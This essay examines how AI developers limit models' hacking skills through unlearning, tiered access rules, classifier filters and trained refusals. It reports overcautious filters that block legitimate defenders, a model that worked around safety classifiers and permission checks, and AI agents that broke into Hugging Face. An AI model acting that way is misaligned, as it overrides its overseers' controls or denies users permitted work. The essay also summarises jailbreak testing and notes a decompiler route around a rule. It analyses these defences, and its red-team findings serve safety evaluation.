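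- In *Reveal and Release* (2025), researchers removed nearly all of a model's coding ability, down to zero on one test, and preserved its ability to solve maths problems.

The last result is encouraging about the technique, since coding and maths also share some of the model's internal mechanisms. But a developer who wants to sell a coding model has to remove one coding skill while keeping the rest. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's knowledge as spread and entangled across its weights, with no identifiable unit to remove.

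Exploit development may be a better target for removal than discovery. Its techniques are covered in specialized write-ups and conference talks, and few programmers need them. A developer could filter that material from the training data and measure the effect on ExploitBench, but no one has published such a result for a model near the frontier. Opus 5 doesn't settle the question, since Anthropic seems to have left out only practice tasks. Still, the model's steep gains suggest that a filtered model would recover some of the skill through general ability.

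### The experiment in Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, nine days after it announced Mythos Preview. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that the model's cyber skills were weaker than Mythos Preview's and that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". "Differentially" presumably means more than other skills, and the wording leaves open whether the efforts worked. The post doesn't explain the method, as Natural 20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* also notes. Anthropic might have penalised successful attacks in reinforcement learning, used something like RMU, or trained the model to be more reluctant.

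In *We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities*, Bathgate couldn't remember another developer trying to weaken its own frontier model. He thought that if the attempt succeeded, the Opus line might split into versions that each excelled at some tasks and lagged at others.

The coding scores below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, and the security scores come from Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, which summarises Anthropic's system card. Anthropic measured all of the scores itself.

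| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering tasks) | 53.4% | 64.3% | 77.8% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 74% | 73% | 83% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Firefox 147 (full exploits) | 0.8% | 1.2% | 72% |

Coding improved by 10.9 points while the security scores hardly moved, which at first sight is what a successful reduction would look like. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.7 closed about 45% of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Had it closed the same share of the gap on CyberGym, it would have scored about 78%, some five points more than it did. A five-point reduction would be real but small. Opus 4.8 reached 78.8% six weeks later, and for that model Anthropic described only leaving cyber training out.

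Even that estimate may be too generous, because the scores have other possible explanations. *Two Red Bars*, a blog post about Anthropic's launch chart, notes that Opus 4.7 also fell 4.4 points on BrowseComp, a web search test, though Anthropic didn't claim to have suppressed that skill. New versions of a model sometimes get worse at things by accident. The CyberGym score also depends on how Anthropic runs the test. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, gives Opus 4.6 a score of 67%, seven points below its score in the comparison with Opus 4.7. That difference is larger than the whole supposed effect. Cybench scores don't settle the question, because the models were already near the maximum.

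Exploitation, the skill a developer would most want to reduce, seems to have grown between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Full Firefox exploits stayed rare, rising from about two in 250 attempts to three, but the rate of partial success (register control) rose from 22.8% to 45.2%. Anthropic's later system card for Opus 4.8 gives a lower figure for Opus 4.7, 35.2% including full exploits, which is still an increase of about half.

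That later card has further scores for Opus 4.7, though none for Opus 4.6. On ExploitBench, Opus 4.7 gained on average 3.7 of the 16 capabilities when the software prompted it to keep trying, compared with 3.2 for the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, 5.5 for Opus 4.8 and 9.9 for Mythos Preview. A flagship model only slightly ahead of an older, cheaper one might be a sign of suppression. On OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic rated Opus 4.7 and 4.8 as roughly equal, and Opus 4.7 had the better top results, reaching 0.8 on three targets when Opus 4.8 never got past 0.6. (The card also settles the discrepancy over Opus 4.8's success rate on that test: 61.5% was the share of targets on which it failed, so 38.5% is right.)

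None of these scores can separate lost skill from lost willingness. If the training made Opus 4.7 more likely to refuse or give up on attack tasks, it would score lower even with its skill intact, and the skill might come back under a different prompt. Anthropic could separate the two by briefly fine-tuning the model on security tasks, as Roland and colleagues did with MaxEnt, and seeing how quickly the scores recovered. It could also measure the effect of the reduction by training a second version of Opus 4.7 without it. Anthropic has published no results from either test. Opus 4.7 still improved at coding, but without that second version for comparison, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it would have improved more without the reduction.

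Anthropic relied on filters rather than the reduction in skill from training to protect the public, and the filters accounted for nearly all of the difference between what Opus 4.7 could do and what customers could get from it. With them switched on, the model's CyberGym score fell from 73.1% to 7.1%, and it scored zero on the Firefox test.

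## Where can a line be drawn between defensive and offensive work?

Anthropic withheld Opus 4.7's vulnerability-finding skill mainly through filters rather than training, and a filter needs a rule about which requests to let through. The rule is hard to write because security teams attack their own systems to test them. A bank, for example, may pay people to try to break in with the same techniques thieves use.

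A developer can draw the line by the step of the work (finding a flaw or exploiting it), the kind of code (source or binary), who owns the code, or who is asking. Anthropic uses all four somewhere in its products. Each blocks some defenders or lets some attackers through.

### Anthropic's four tiers

After Fable 5 returned to sale in July 2026, Anthropic published its Cyber Safeguards and Jailbreak Framework, which sorts security requests into four tiers. Anthropic trains its classifiers to tell the tiers apart.

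| Tier | Example | Anthropic's reasoning | What Fable 5's filters do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Attackers gain far more from it than defenders | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, or writing an exploit | Security professionals do it daily, but it imitates a real attack | Block it for the public |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that anyone can reach over the internet | It tends to help defence more than offence | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
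| Benign use | Fixing a vulnerability that someone has already identified | There is little or no chance of abuse | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

Defenders also do some of the prohibited things. Getting malware past antivirus software is in the top tier, but a team that a bank hires to test its antivirus has to try it. Anthropic acknowledges this and blocks the technique anyway, because it can do a lot of harm and is common in real attacks.

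Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk tier differ in who is doing the work and under what authority. The text of a request usually doesn't show either, so Anthropic blocks the whole tier for the public until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts.

Anthropic's filters also block some requests that its tiers are meant to allow, because a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this band of mostly harmless blocked requests the "safety margin", and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

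### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

The most obvious line is between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. In April, Anthropic described finding and fixing vulnerabilities as the defensive use of Mythos Preview's skill, and designing exploits as the offensive use. In the framework, Anthropic adds that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from reading the same reports, and says that security researchers and the US government have long held this view.

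That argument depends on people reporting the flaws they find. If someone finds a flaw with a public model and doesn't report it, defenders gain nothing.

Defensive work can also involve building attacks. Suppose a company's scanner reports 500 flaws and its staff can fix 20 this week. They need to know which flaws an attacker could use, and the surest way to find out is to try to build the attack. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) argues that finding a flaw and writing it up protects nobody, and that what matters is whether an attacker can exploit it, which systems are at risk, and whether the fix reaches the software people are running.

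Security teams often confirm that a flaw is real with a proof of concept, a small demonstration of it. For the parser from the earlier example, this could be a message with a 65-character name that crashes the program. Proofs of concept were central to the dispute that took Fable 5 off the market in June. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon had found a jailbreak that got Fable to write proofs of concept. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said that the prompts were of a kind meant to support defensive work and that nobody had used the model for mass exploitation.

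Both sides had a point, because a proof of concept can be the first stage of an exploit. The message that crashes the parser becomes an attack if somebody replaces the extra characters with carefully chosen ones. None of ExploitBench's 16 capabilities is a natural technical cutoff. A rule that allows a crash and forbids running the attacker's code still has to cover the 14 or so capabilities in between. Forbidding most of those would leave defenders guessing how severe a bug is, while allowing most of them would give attackers most of an exploit.

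A published patch shows where the flaw was. Anyone who reads the parser's one-line patch learns that older copies accept overlong names, so an attacker can skip discovery and look for victims who haven't updated. Anthropic gives this as a reason for blocking the automatic generation of exploits. With its filters off, Opus 5 could write such exploits on ExploitBench, which gives the model the patch. Only the block on exploits helps against this kind of attacker, who doesn't need help with discovery, because explaining what a patch changed is ordinary programming work that a coding model can hardly refuse.

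Anthropic tried to block Fable 5 from what it calls high-uplift vulnerability finding, meaning the search for flaws that other widely available models can't find. It thought it better to let Fable find and fix flaws that many models could find anyway.

The standard therefore changes as other models improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool could, that would have been a serious failure. Today every scanner detects it, so the same finding gives an attacker nothing new.

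The standard makes sense as a way of measuring harm, but it is hard for a filter to apply. When a programmer asks a model to check a parser for bugs, neither the programmer nor the filter can tell whether the worst bug is easy or hard to find. The filter has to allow or block the request before the search is over, or else stop the model halfway through an answer. This is presumably part of why Fable 5 blocked so much harmless work.

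### Source code and compiled binaries

About three weeks later, Anthropic replaced that standard with a simpler one for Opus 5. Anthropic said anyone could ask Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code without being vetted. It still blocked the public from using the model to find vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, conduct penetration tests or generate exploits. The filters otherwise covered the same kinds of request as Fable 5's.

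Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions than on Fable 5, which gives an idea of how much ordinary work the old rules had interrupted. The new source-code rule probably doesn't account for all of the reduction, because Anthropic also reduced false alarms on tasks it had always meant to allow, such as patching known flaws and responding to a break-in.

One reason to draw the line between source code and binaries is that access to source code suggests a defender, since outsiders usually have only the binary. Programmers also create new vulnerabilities every day, and a model that points them out before release keeps them from reaching customers. Searching a binary for flaws is more often an attacker's technique, though Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for it. The rule is also much easier to enforce than one based on uplift or intent,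 because source code and machine code look different.

Anthropic tested the rule on a sample of real requests, which a language model sorted by type. Opus 5 blocked far fewer searches of source code than Fable 5 did, and only slightly fewer searches of binaries. This is good evidence that the filters follow the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule separates defenders from attackers, because Anthropic classed source-code searches as leaning towards defence and binary searches as leaning towards misuse. The test didn't measure how many of the people searching source code had bad intentions.

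Access to source code is least useful for separating defensive from offensive work when the software is open source. Anyone can download the source of Linux, Firefox or FFmpeg, so having it is no evidence of a person's intentions. Opus 5 was good at finding flaws in such programs on Anthropic's own OSS-Fuzz test, and a criminal can run the same kind of search on a program that thousands of companies depend on.

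Anthropic's best answer to the concern that attackers can use Opus 5 to find vulnerabilities is probably that maintainers can use it too, and that it won't write the exploit. The first point helps if maintainers search and patch as fast as attackers search. Many open-source projects have one or two volunteers, and an attacker needs only one flaw that they missed. The attacker can then ask another model or a person to write the exploit.

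Anthropic's rule also has a loophole for closed software. Free tools called decompilers turn a binary back into something resembling source code, though without the names and comments the programmers wrote. To enforce the rule, Anthropic has to treat this output as a binary, but a user could first have another model tidy it up until it looked like ordinary code.

Many defenders have only binaries. This is true of every customer of a closed product, including a hospital that runs an old scanner whose maker no longer updates it. Researchers who study firmware, the software built into devices such as routers, also work mostly from binaries. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how CERT Polska, a Polish cyber-response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's routers. CERT Polska confirmed that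 the fixes stopped attacks it had observed. MikroTik doesn't publish the full source of RouterOS, so the team presumably studied the compiled software. The public version of Opus 5 is meant to refuse to search binaries for vulnerabilities.

Malware analysts have the same need, because criminals don't share their source code. Anthropic puts the reverse engineering of malware in its benign tier, so in principle an analyst can ask a public model what a suspicious program does. But if the program breaks in through an unknown flaw, the analyst also has to identify that flaw, which means looking for a vulnerability in a binary. Anthropic also lists malware analysis among the tasks that its Cyber Verification Program opens up, which suggests that the public filters often interfere with it.

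Access to source code is a fairly good sign that someone is a defender if the software is closed and commercial, but almost no sign if it is open source. A rule based on source access suits companies that write software much better than companies that only buy it.

### Your own code and other people's

Drawing the line at ownership comes close to how the law and professional ethics treat hacking. People may attack their own systems, but they need permission to attack anyone else's. This line is hard for a filter to apply because a stolen or copied program looks the same as one that belongs to the user, and anyone can claim to own it.

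Anthropic uses ownership of the target to draw the line only for customers it has already checked. By default, members of the Cyber Verification Program may work only on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure. A security firm needs separate approval for each service it offers to clients. In the simplest arrangement, the client gets finished reports that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. In-house red teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

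Anthropic makes an exception for bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who find and report flaws in its products. It counts this work as internal use if the researcher works independently and follows the scheme's rules. Without the exception, the program would shut out many of the people who make other companies' software safer. But when an unvetted user asks for the same work, Anthropic puts it in the high-risk tier, next to hacking.

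A strict ownership rule would forbid much of the most useful defensive work. Most commercial products contain open-source components that somebody else wrote, and their users have good reason to check them. OpenAI reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, used its models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions rely on. ENISA and its sister team CERT-EU also reviewed 27 software projects with several companies' models. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them as genuine. OpenAI has an interest in publicising these results, but the maintainers had no incentive to confirm false reports.

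### Who is asking

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine rules based on the content of a request, which apply to everyone, with rules based on who is asking. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier of its program, however trusted the customer. Whether it allows most other work depends on the customer's tier.

OpenAI draws its main line between Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak Blue is for finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for authorised vulnerability research, validating exploits and testing systems by attacking them. The table compares this with Anthropic's divisions.

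| Work | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching source code for flaws | Open to the public on Opus 5 | Blue, where the public filters block it |
| Analysing malware | Meant to be open to the public, with Defense Access for people whom the filters block | Blue |
| Confirming that an attacker could use a flaw | Defense Access | Red |
| Writing exploits and running penetration tests | Red Team Access, for organisations only | Red, for approved organisations and individuals |

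The border between Blue and Red is roughly the one between discovery and exploitation, so it has the same weakness. Defenders who want proof that a flaw is dangerous before ranking it need Red, although OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue. Blue leaves GPT‑5.6 Sol's trained refusals in place, so the model still refuses requests such as attacking a live system. TrustedSec, a consultancy that attacks clients' systems at their request and advises them on defence, announced in October that it plans to use both tiers where OpenAI approves.

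OpenAI lets individual researchers apply for Red, whereas Anthropic admits individuals only to its lowest tier. To limit the risk of stolen accounts, OpenAI requires every individual account in Daybreak to use a hardware security key from September.

OpenAI relies on intermediaries to serve organisations that are too small to qualify for the models or to run them themselves. Help Net Security lists sixteen partners, including IBM, CrowdStrike and Sophos, that can use the models on a client's behalf without giving the client access to them. A small hospital that uses a partner doesn't have to prove its competence to OpenAI, but it has to pay the partner, and the controls on the work depend on their contract.

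Of the four criteria, only identity addresses the difference that Anthropic calls decisive in the high-risk tier. Checking it means paperwork and delays for applicants. A small testing firm without industry accreditation must show Anthropic a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of a recent job. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Red Team Access in two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. Approved users can still be refused help with work that their tier allows.

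### What the limits cost defenders

The clearest example of how restricting models can hinder defenders is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, which ran on OpenAI's models. Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help it analyse the attack. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* reports that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models because of their limits on security work, so it used GLM‑5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

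Anthropic's framework puts log analysis and incident response in the benign tier, so its filters should have allowed this work. They probably blocked it because the records of an attack contain the attacker's commands and code, and a filter that judges content reacts to them no matter who is asking. Vetting in advance would have solved the problem, but a company under attack can't easily wait two days for approval. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US* (2026), the episode raised fears that the limits would drive customers to Chinese rivals.

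Axios reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* describes how limits meant for criminals also hinder network defenders and researchers who study attacks. In *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, Antipov (2026) writes that the models may refuse to analyse how a flaw could be exploited even when the product's owner has given permission. Some researchers have moved to open models, which they can run on their own computers, according to Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA, OpenAI et Anthropic font fuir les* (2026).

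Many of these researchers argue that the limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models without any filters. But defenders can use Opus 5 on source code and can download the same open models, although some companies forbid their staff to use Chinese ones. The argument is stronger for attackers who jailbreak a leading model or use a stolen account, because they get skill that researchers who follow the terms of service have to apply for.

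How much the open models matter depends on how good they are at the skills American companies withhold. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January. It was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT‑5.2, the leading models of the time, on structured security tasks, but weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. A researcher who switched to it then lost some of the skill that mattered most, though Lawfare also notes that researchers are getting better at finding bugs with open models. Attackers also use open models. CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

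Open models may also become less useful for avoiding the limits. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive abilities than before, and that Alibaba didn't publish the weights of its newest Qwen model. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If the other Chinese companies follow, researchers who switched from American models will face similar limits in new Chinese ones. Older models such as GLM‑5.2 will stay available to both defenders and attackers.

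## Can filters turn one model into a public and a restricted version?

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. The two have identical weights, but filters around Fable 5 withhold most of the security skill available in Mythos 5. The filters stopped nearly everyone who asked directly for help with an attack. Skilled testers trying to get round them made progress within hours, but by the end of June none had found a bypass that worked for most kinds of attack. The filters also blocked some requests from ordinary programmers.

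### From request to fallback

Suppose somebody asks Fable 5 to turn the parser's missing length check into a working attack. According to Anthropic's system card for the two models, the request goes through up to two stages of screening. First, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained to recognise harmful security work. The system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation.

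Running a probe first presumably takes less compute than running a second language model over every conversation, because Fable 5 produces the activations anyway and reading them takes little extra. But the second model never checks conversations that the probe lets through, so the probe has to flag generously and leave the second model to clear the harmless ones.

Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges about hacking and on variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worried about most. It then used its own automated attackers to generate new attacks, which it added to the training data. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because it thinks widespread abuse depends on them.

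What happens after a block depends on the product:

- In Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and a notice tells the user which model replied.
- In the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, there is no fallback by default. The software gets a refusal with a category that gives the reason. Developers can send the request to another model themselves or opt in to automatic fallback.
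- In some other interfaces, fallback is always on and the customer can't change it.

Because the app falls back to Opus 4.8, a programmer whose harmless question triggers the filter still gets a good answer. Anthropic can therefore set the filter more strictly than it could if every mistake ended in a refusal. An attacker also gets Opus 4.8, presumably with the looser cyber filters it has by default, so the design withholds only the difference between the two models, which is large on exploits.

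The notice also helps attackers, who can learn from it which wording triggers the filter. Anthropic could prevent this by switching models silently, but then honest users would suspect a hidden downgrade whenever they got a disappointing answer.

### When nobody tries to evade the filters

Anthropic's launch post says Fable 5 made no progress on the company's cyber evaluations when the filters blocked flagged requests outright. Nobody tried to evade the filters in those tests. On ExploitBench, the filters flagged 407 of the 410 runs, and Anthropic doesn't say how the other three ended.

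The flag came after 27 turns on average, out of a possible 300. It probably didn't come sooner because an exploit attempt starts with reading code and building the program, as any debugging session does. With fallback on, Fable 5 could therefore do the first couple of dozen turns and Opus 4.8 the rest. Because Fable 5's filters fired consistently on every evaluation, Anthropic concludes that it gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. But Anthropic published no cyber scores for Fable 5 with fallback on, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.8 does better on a task that a stronger model has started.

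An outside tester that Anthropic doesn't name sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the tester added any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The tester rated Fable 5's safeguards as the most robust of any model it had tried. However, known jailbreaks are the easiest kind to defend against because a developer can train its classifiers on them, so the result is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a new one.

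### When skilled testers try

Anthropic distinguishes task-specific jailbreaks, which unblock a particular task, from universal jailbreaks, which unblock most or all kinds of attack at once. Universal jailbreaks are worse because the attacker doesn't have to find a new one for every step.

Before launch, Anthropic had several groups look for both kinds. Most worked from a set of short attack tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete. Anthropic chose easy tasks so that a failure would mean the safeguards had worked, not that the model was too weak.

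| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5's final filters | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then several steps of some longer tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
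| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt one method, about five more seeking a universal one | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, none universal |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours | None, on a ransomware task |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

AISI's result is the most worrying. Within hours, its testers got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. The unnamed tester's 30 public jailbreaks had never worked on requests of this kind. After two more days, AISI's testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack using tools, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. AISI called these findings interim and was still changing its method when Anthropic launched the model. It also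 warned against treating the time it took as a measure of the filters' strength, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks as it went. A second attempt could well be faster.

Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They roughly did so against AISI if breaking them means getting a complete long attack from the model, but not if it means getting a useful answer to a dangerous question.

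The bug bounty is weaker evidence than it appears in the launch post. The post cites more than 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, but testers spent nearly all of those hours attacking Opus 4.8 with similar filters, not Fable 5. The second-stage classifier was the same, but Anthropic has to train a separate probe for each model. Unlike paying attackers, the contestants also had no API access for automating attacks on a large scale and couldn't rewind the conversation after a block.

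Anthropic used a version of Opus 4.7 without safeguards to steer other models through the short tasks, and this automated attacker could rewind and start again. It got Opus 4.7 with its default filters to complete 73% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 57% and Fable 5 only 5%. This is the best evidence that the new filters are much stronger than the old ones, because the same attacker worked on the same tasks each time. But the comparison depends on how good the attacker is, and people at Trajectory Labs got a Firefox exploit from a model with filters very like Fable 5's. Five days of skilled work is a serious obstacle for an amateur but not for a state or a well-funded gang.

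In the launch post, Anthropic concedes that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale. Anthropic later said that it suspected no developer could currently achieve perfect resistance, and that testers had worked on Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal bypass.

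### The first public bypass

The Amazon jailbreak that led to the US export controls got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass exposed no unusual capability. The company repeated the work with other models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

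Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for how serious a jailbreak is. It scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. If the first score is zero, the others don't count and the jailbreak is rated "informational". By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score zero or close to it.

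It makes sense to judge a bypass by what it adds to an attacker's options, because someone who can get the same help from Haiku 4.5 has no reason to trick Fable 5. Anthropic clearly benefits from a scale on which its own first public failure scores very low, but a better objection is that Amazon's researchers may have stopped once they had made their point. The retests show that weaker models could make the same findings, but they don't show that the same method would have failed on harder targets.

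The company trained a new classifier to block the method and says it succeeds in over 99% of cases. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the next version. Critical is the top level of the severity scale, so this doesn't rule out that someone has found a high-severity jailbreak, one level below.

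### Who pays for the false alarms

Anthropic's early data showed that fallback happened in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. The Hacker News, a security news site, points out that this figure counts every fallback, including justified ones, so it is an upper limit on disruption rather than a false-positive rate. The figure also includes fallbacks unrelated to security, triggered by separate classifiers for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival.

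A filter that flags only a small share of sessions can still block mostly innocent people. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 sessions are malicious, and that the filter catches 99 of them but also flags 3% of the harmless sessions. It then flags about 3,100 sessions, or 3% of the total, and about 97% of those are harmless. These numbers are invented, but any filter that looks for rare behaviour among many ordinary users has this problem.

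The average also doesn't show who gets blocked. If 4% of sessions involved security work, the filter could interrupt every one of them and the overall rate would still be under 5%. A network defender might see a fallback every hour even if a web designer never sees one. A rate for people who do security work would be much more informative, but Anthropic hasn't given one for Fable 5.

Many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. When Anthropic defended the model, it acknowledged the complaints and presented them as a sign of how strong the safeguards were. In the month before launch, it had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. It had also chosen to put coverage ahead of precision, accepting overly broad safeguards so that it could release the model sooner.

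Anthropic says the new classifier that fixed Amazon's bypass flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This is expected, because a classifier that blocks Amazon's method will also catch people looking for bugs in their own programs. Each time a developer closes a gap like this, the model becomes somewhat less useful to the ordinary customers it was released for.

Fable 5.1 allows everyone to search source code for vulnerabilities, under a rule Anthropic introduced with Opus 5, and its filters produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more often than Opus 5's because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which is better at attacks. More capable models may continue to bring more interruptions unless the classifiers improve as quickly as the models do.

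### Astra's refusals are part of the model

OpenAI relies more on training the model itself to refuse. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version of GPT‑6 Astra does secure code review and patching, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it refuses to create even proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI also runs classifiers around the model and analyses use afterwards. It had found with GPT‑5.6 Sol that trained refusals alone stopped nearly all advanced requests, and it invested further in them for Astra.

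OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how OpenAI builds such tests. Attacker models write prompts designed to beat earlier GPT models, so those models are bound to do badly. Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had learned to recognise the attacks. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers it uses in the public product, so attackers would face more safeguards there than the 91.5% reflects.

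On its own, a 91.5% refusal rate wouldn't stop a persistent attacker. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and repeated attempts might draw attention to the account. In OpenAI's harder test, an automated attacker adjusts its approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on that test too.

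OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary that the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky. Astra then refuses most dual-use requests that it would otherwise accept. This also gives OpenAI more than one level of strictness from a single set of weights, but through behaviour trained into the model.

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same weights, so Anthropic can't train a firm refusal to write exploits into them without making Mythos 5 of little use to its vetted users. Anthropic does train its models to decline dangerous requests, but its classifiers have to do most of the blocking for dual-use work, and little else blocks these requests if the classifiers fail. Astra still refuses when someone gets past its classifiers, but OpenAI has to train a separate model, GPT‑6 Cyber, for customers who need the refusals removed.

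OpenAI's approach also inconveniences legitimate users. The company warned before launch that Astra's safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately wanted, including for defenders. Astra also has a monitor that checks whether the model exceeds its permissions. OpenAI says this monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may then have to review the action. In the API, the task stops.

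Approved defenders face fewer obstacles. In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue access raised Astra's completion rate on vulnerability discovery, analysis and patching tasks to 100%. Attack work stayed off limits even with that access.

### What the design puts at stake

Selling one model as two products lets a developer train only one model and change what each product allows without training another. Anthropic tightened Fable 5's filters less than three weeks after the Amazon report, and by September it had opened source-code searches to everyone. A developer that had left the skill out of the model could not have sold a stronger version to defenders or loosened the rules as rival models caught up.

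The drawback is that Fable 5 contains the whole skill, so only the strength of its filters keeps the public from using it. Someone who gets past all of Fable 5's filters has Mythos 5, whereas someone who gets past the filters on Opus 4.8 has a model that almost never finishes an exploit on ExploitBench.

Failures of a filter also tend to reach many people at once, because a universal jailbreak posted online would work for everyone until Anthropic had trained a fix. The harm would depend on how quickly the company noticed. Anthropic has set up a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It also now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. These measures work best on jailbreaks that somebody reports or uses carelessly, so a criminal group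 that kept its method private and used it sparingly could go unnoticed for much longer.

A filter also protects only where the developer has switched it on. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's production safeguards were off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. If the company's own judgement is right, the incident is good evidence for filters, but it also shows the risk of relying on them, because the agents had the model's full skill as soon as the filters were off.

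The model itself may also find a way around a control. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These cases and other lapses together made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The controls involved weren't necessarily the filters that separate Fable from Mythos, but the developer still can't assume that a model will stay passive behind a filter.

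The filters are separate classifiers on the developer's servers, so a thief who copied only the weights would have a working, unfiltered Mythos 5. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 says that a sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unfiltered biological skill, for instance by stealing the weights, though Anthropic doesn't think such attackers are prioritizing this. The card makes no such statement about hacking, but both skills are in the same weights, so a theft would expose both.

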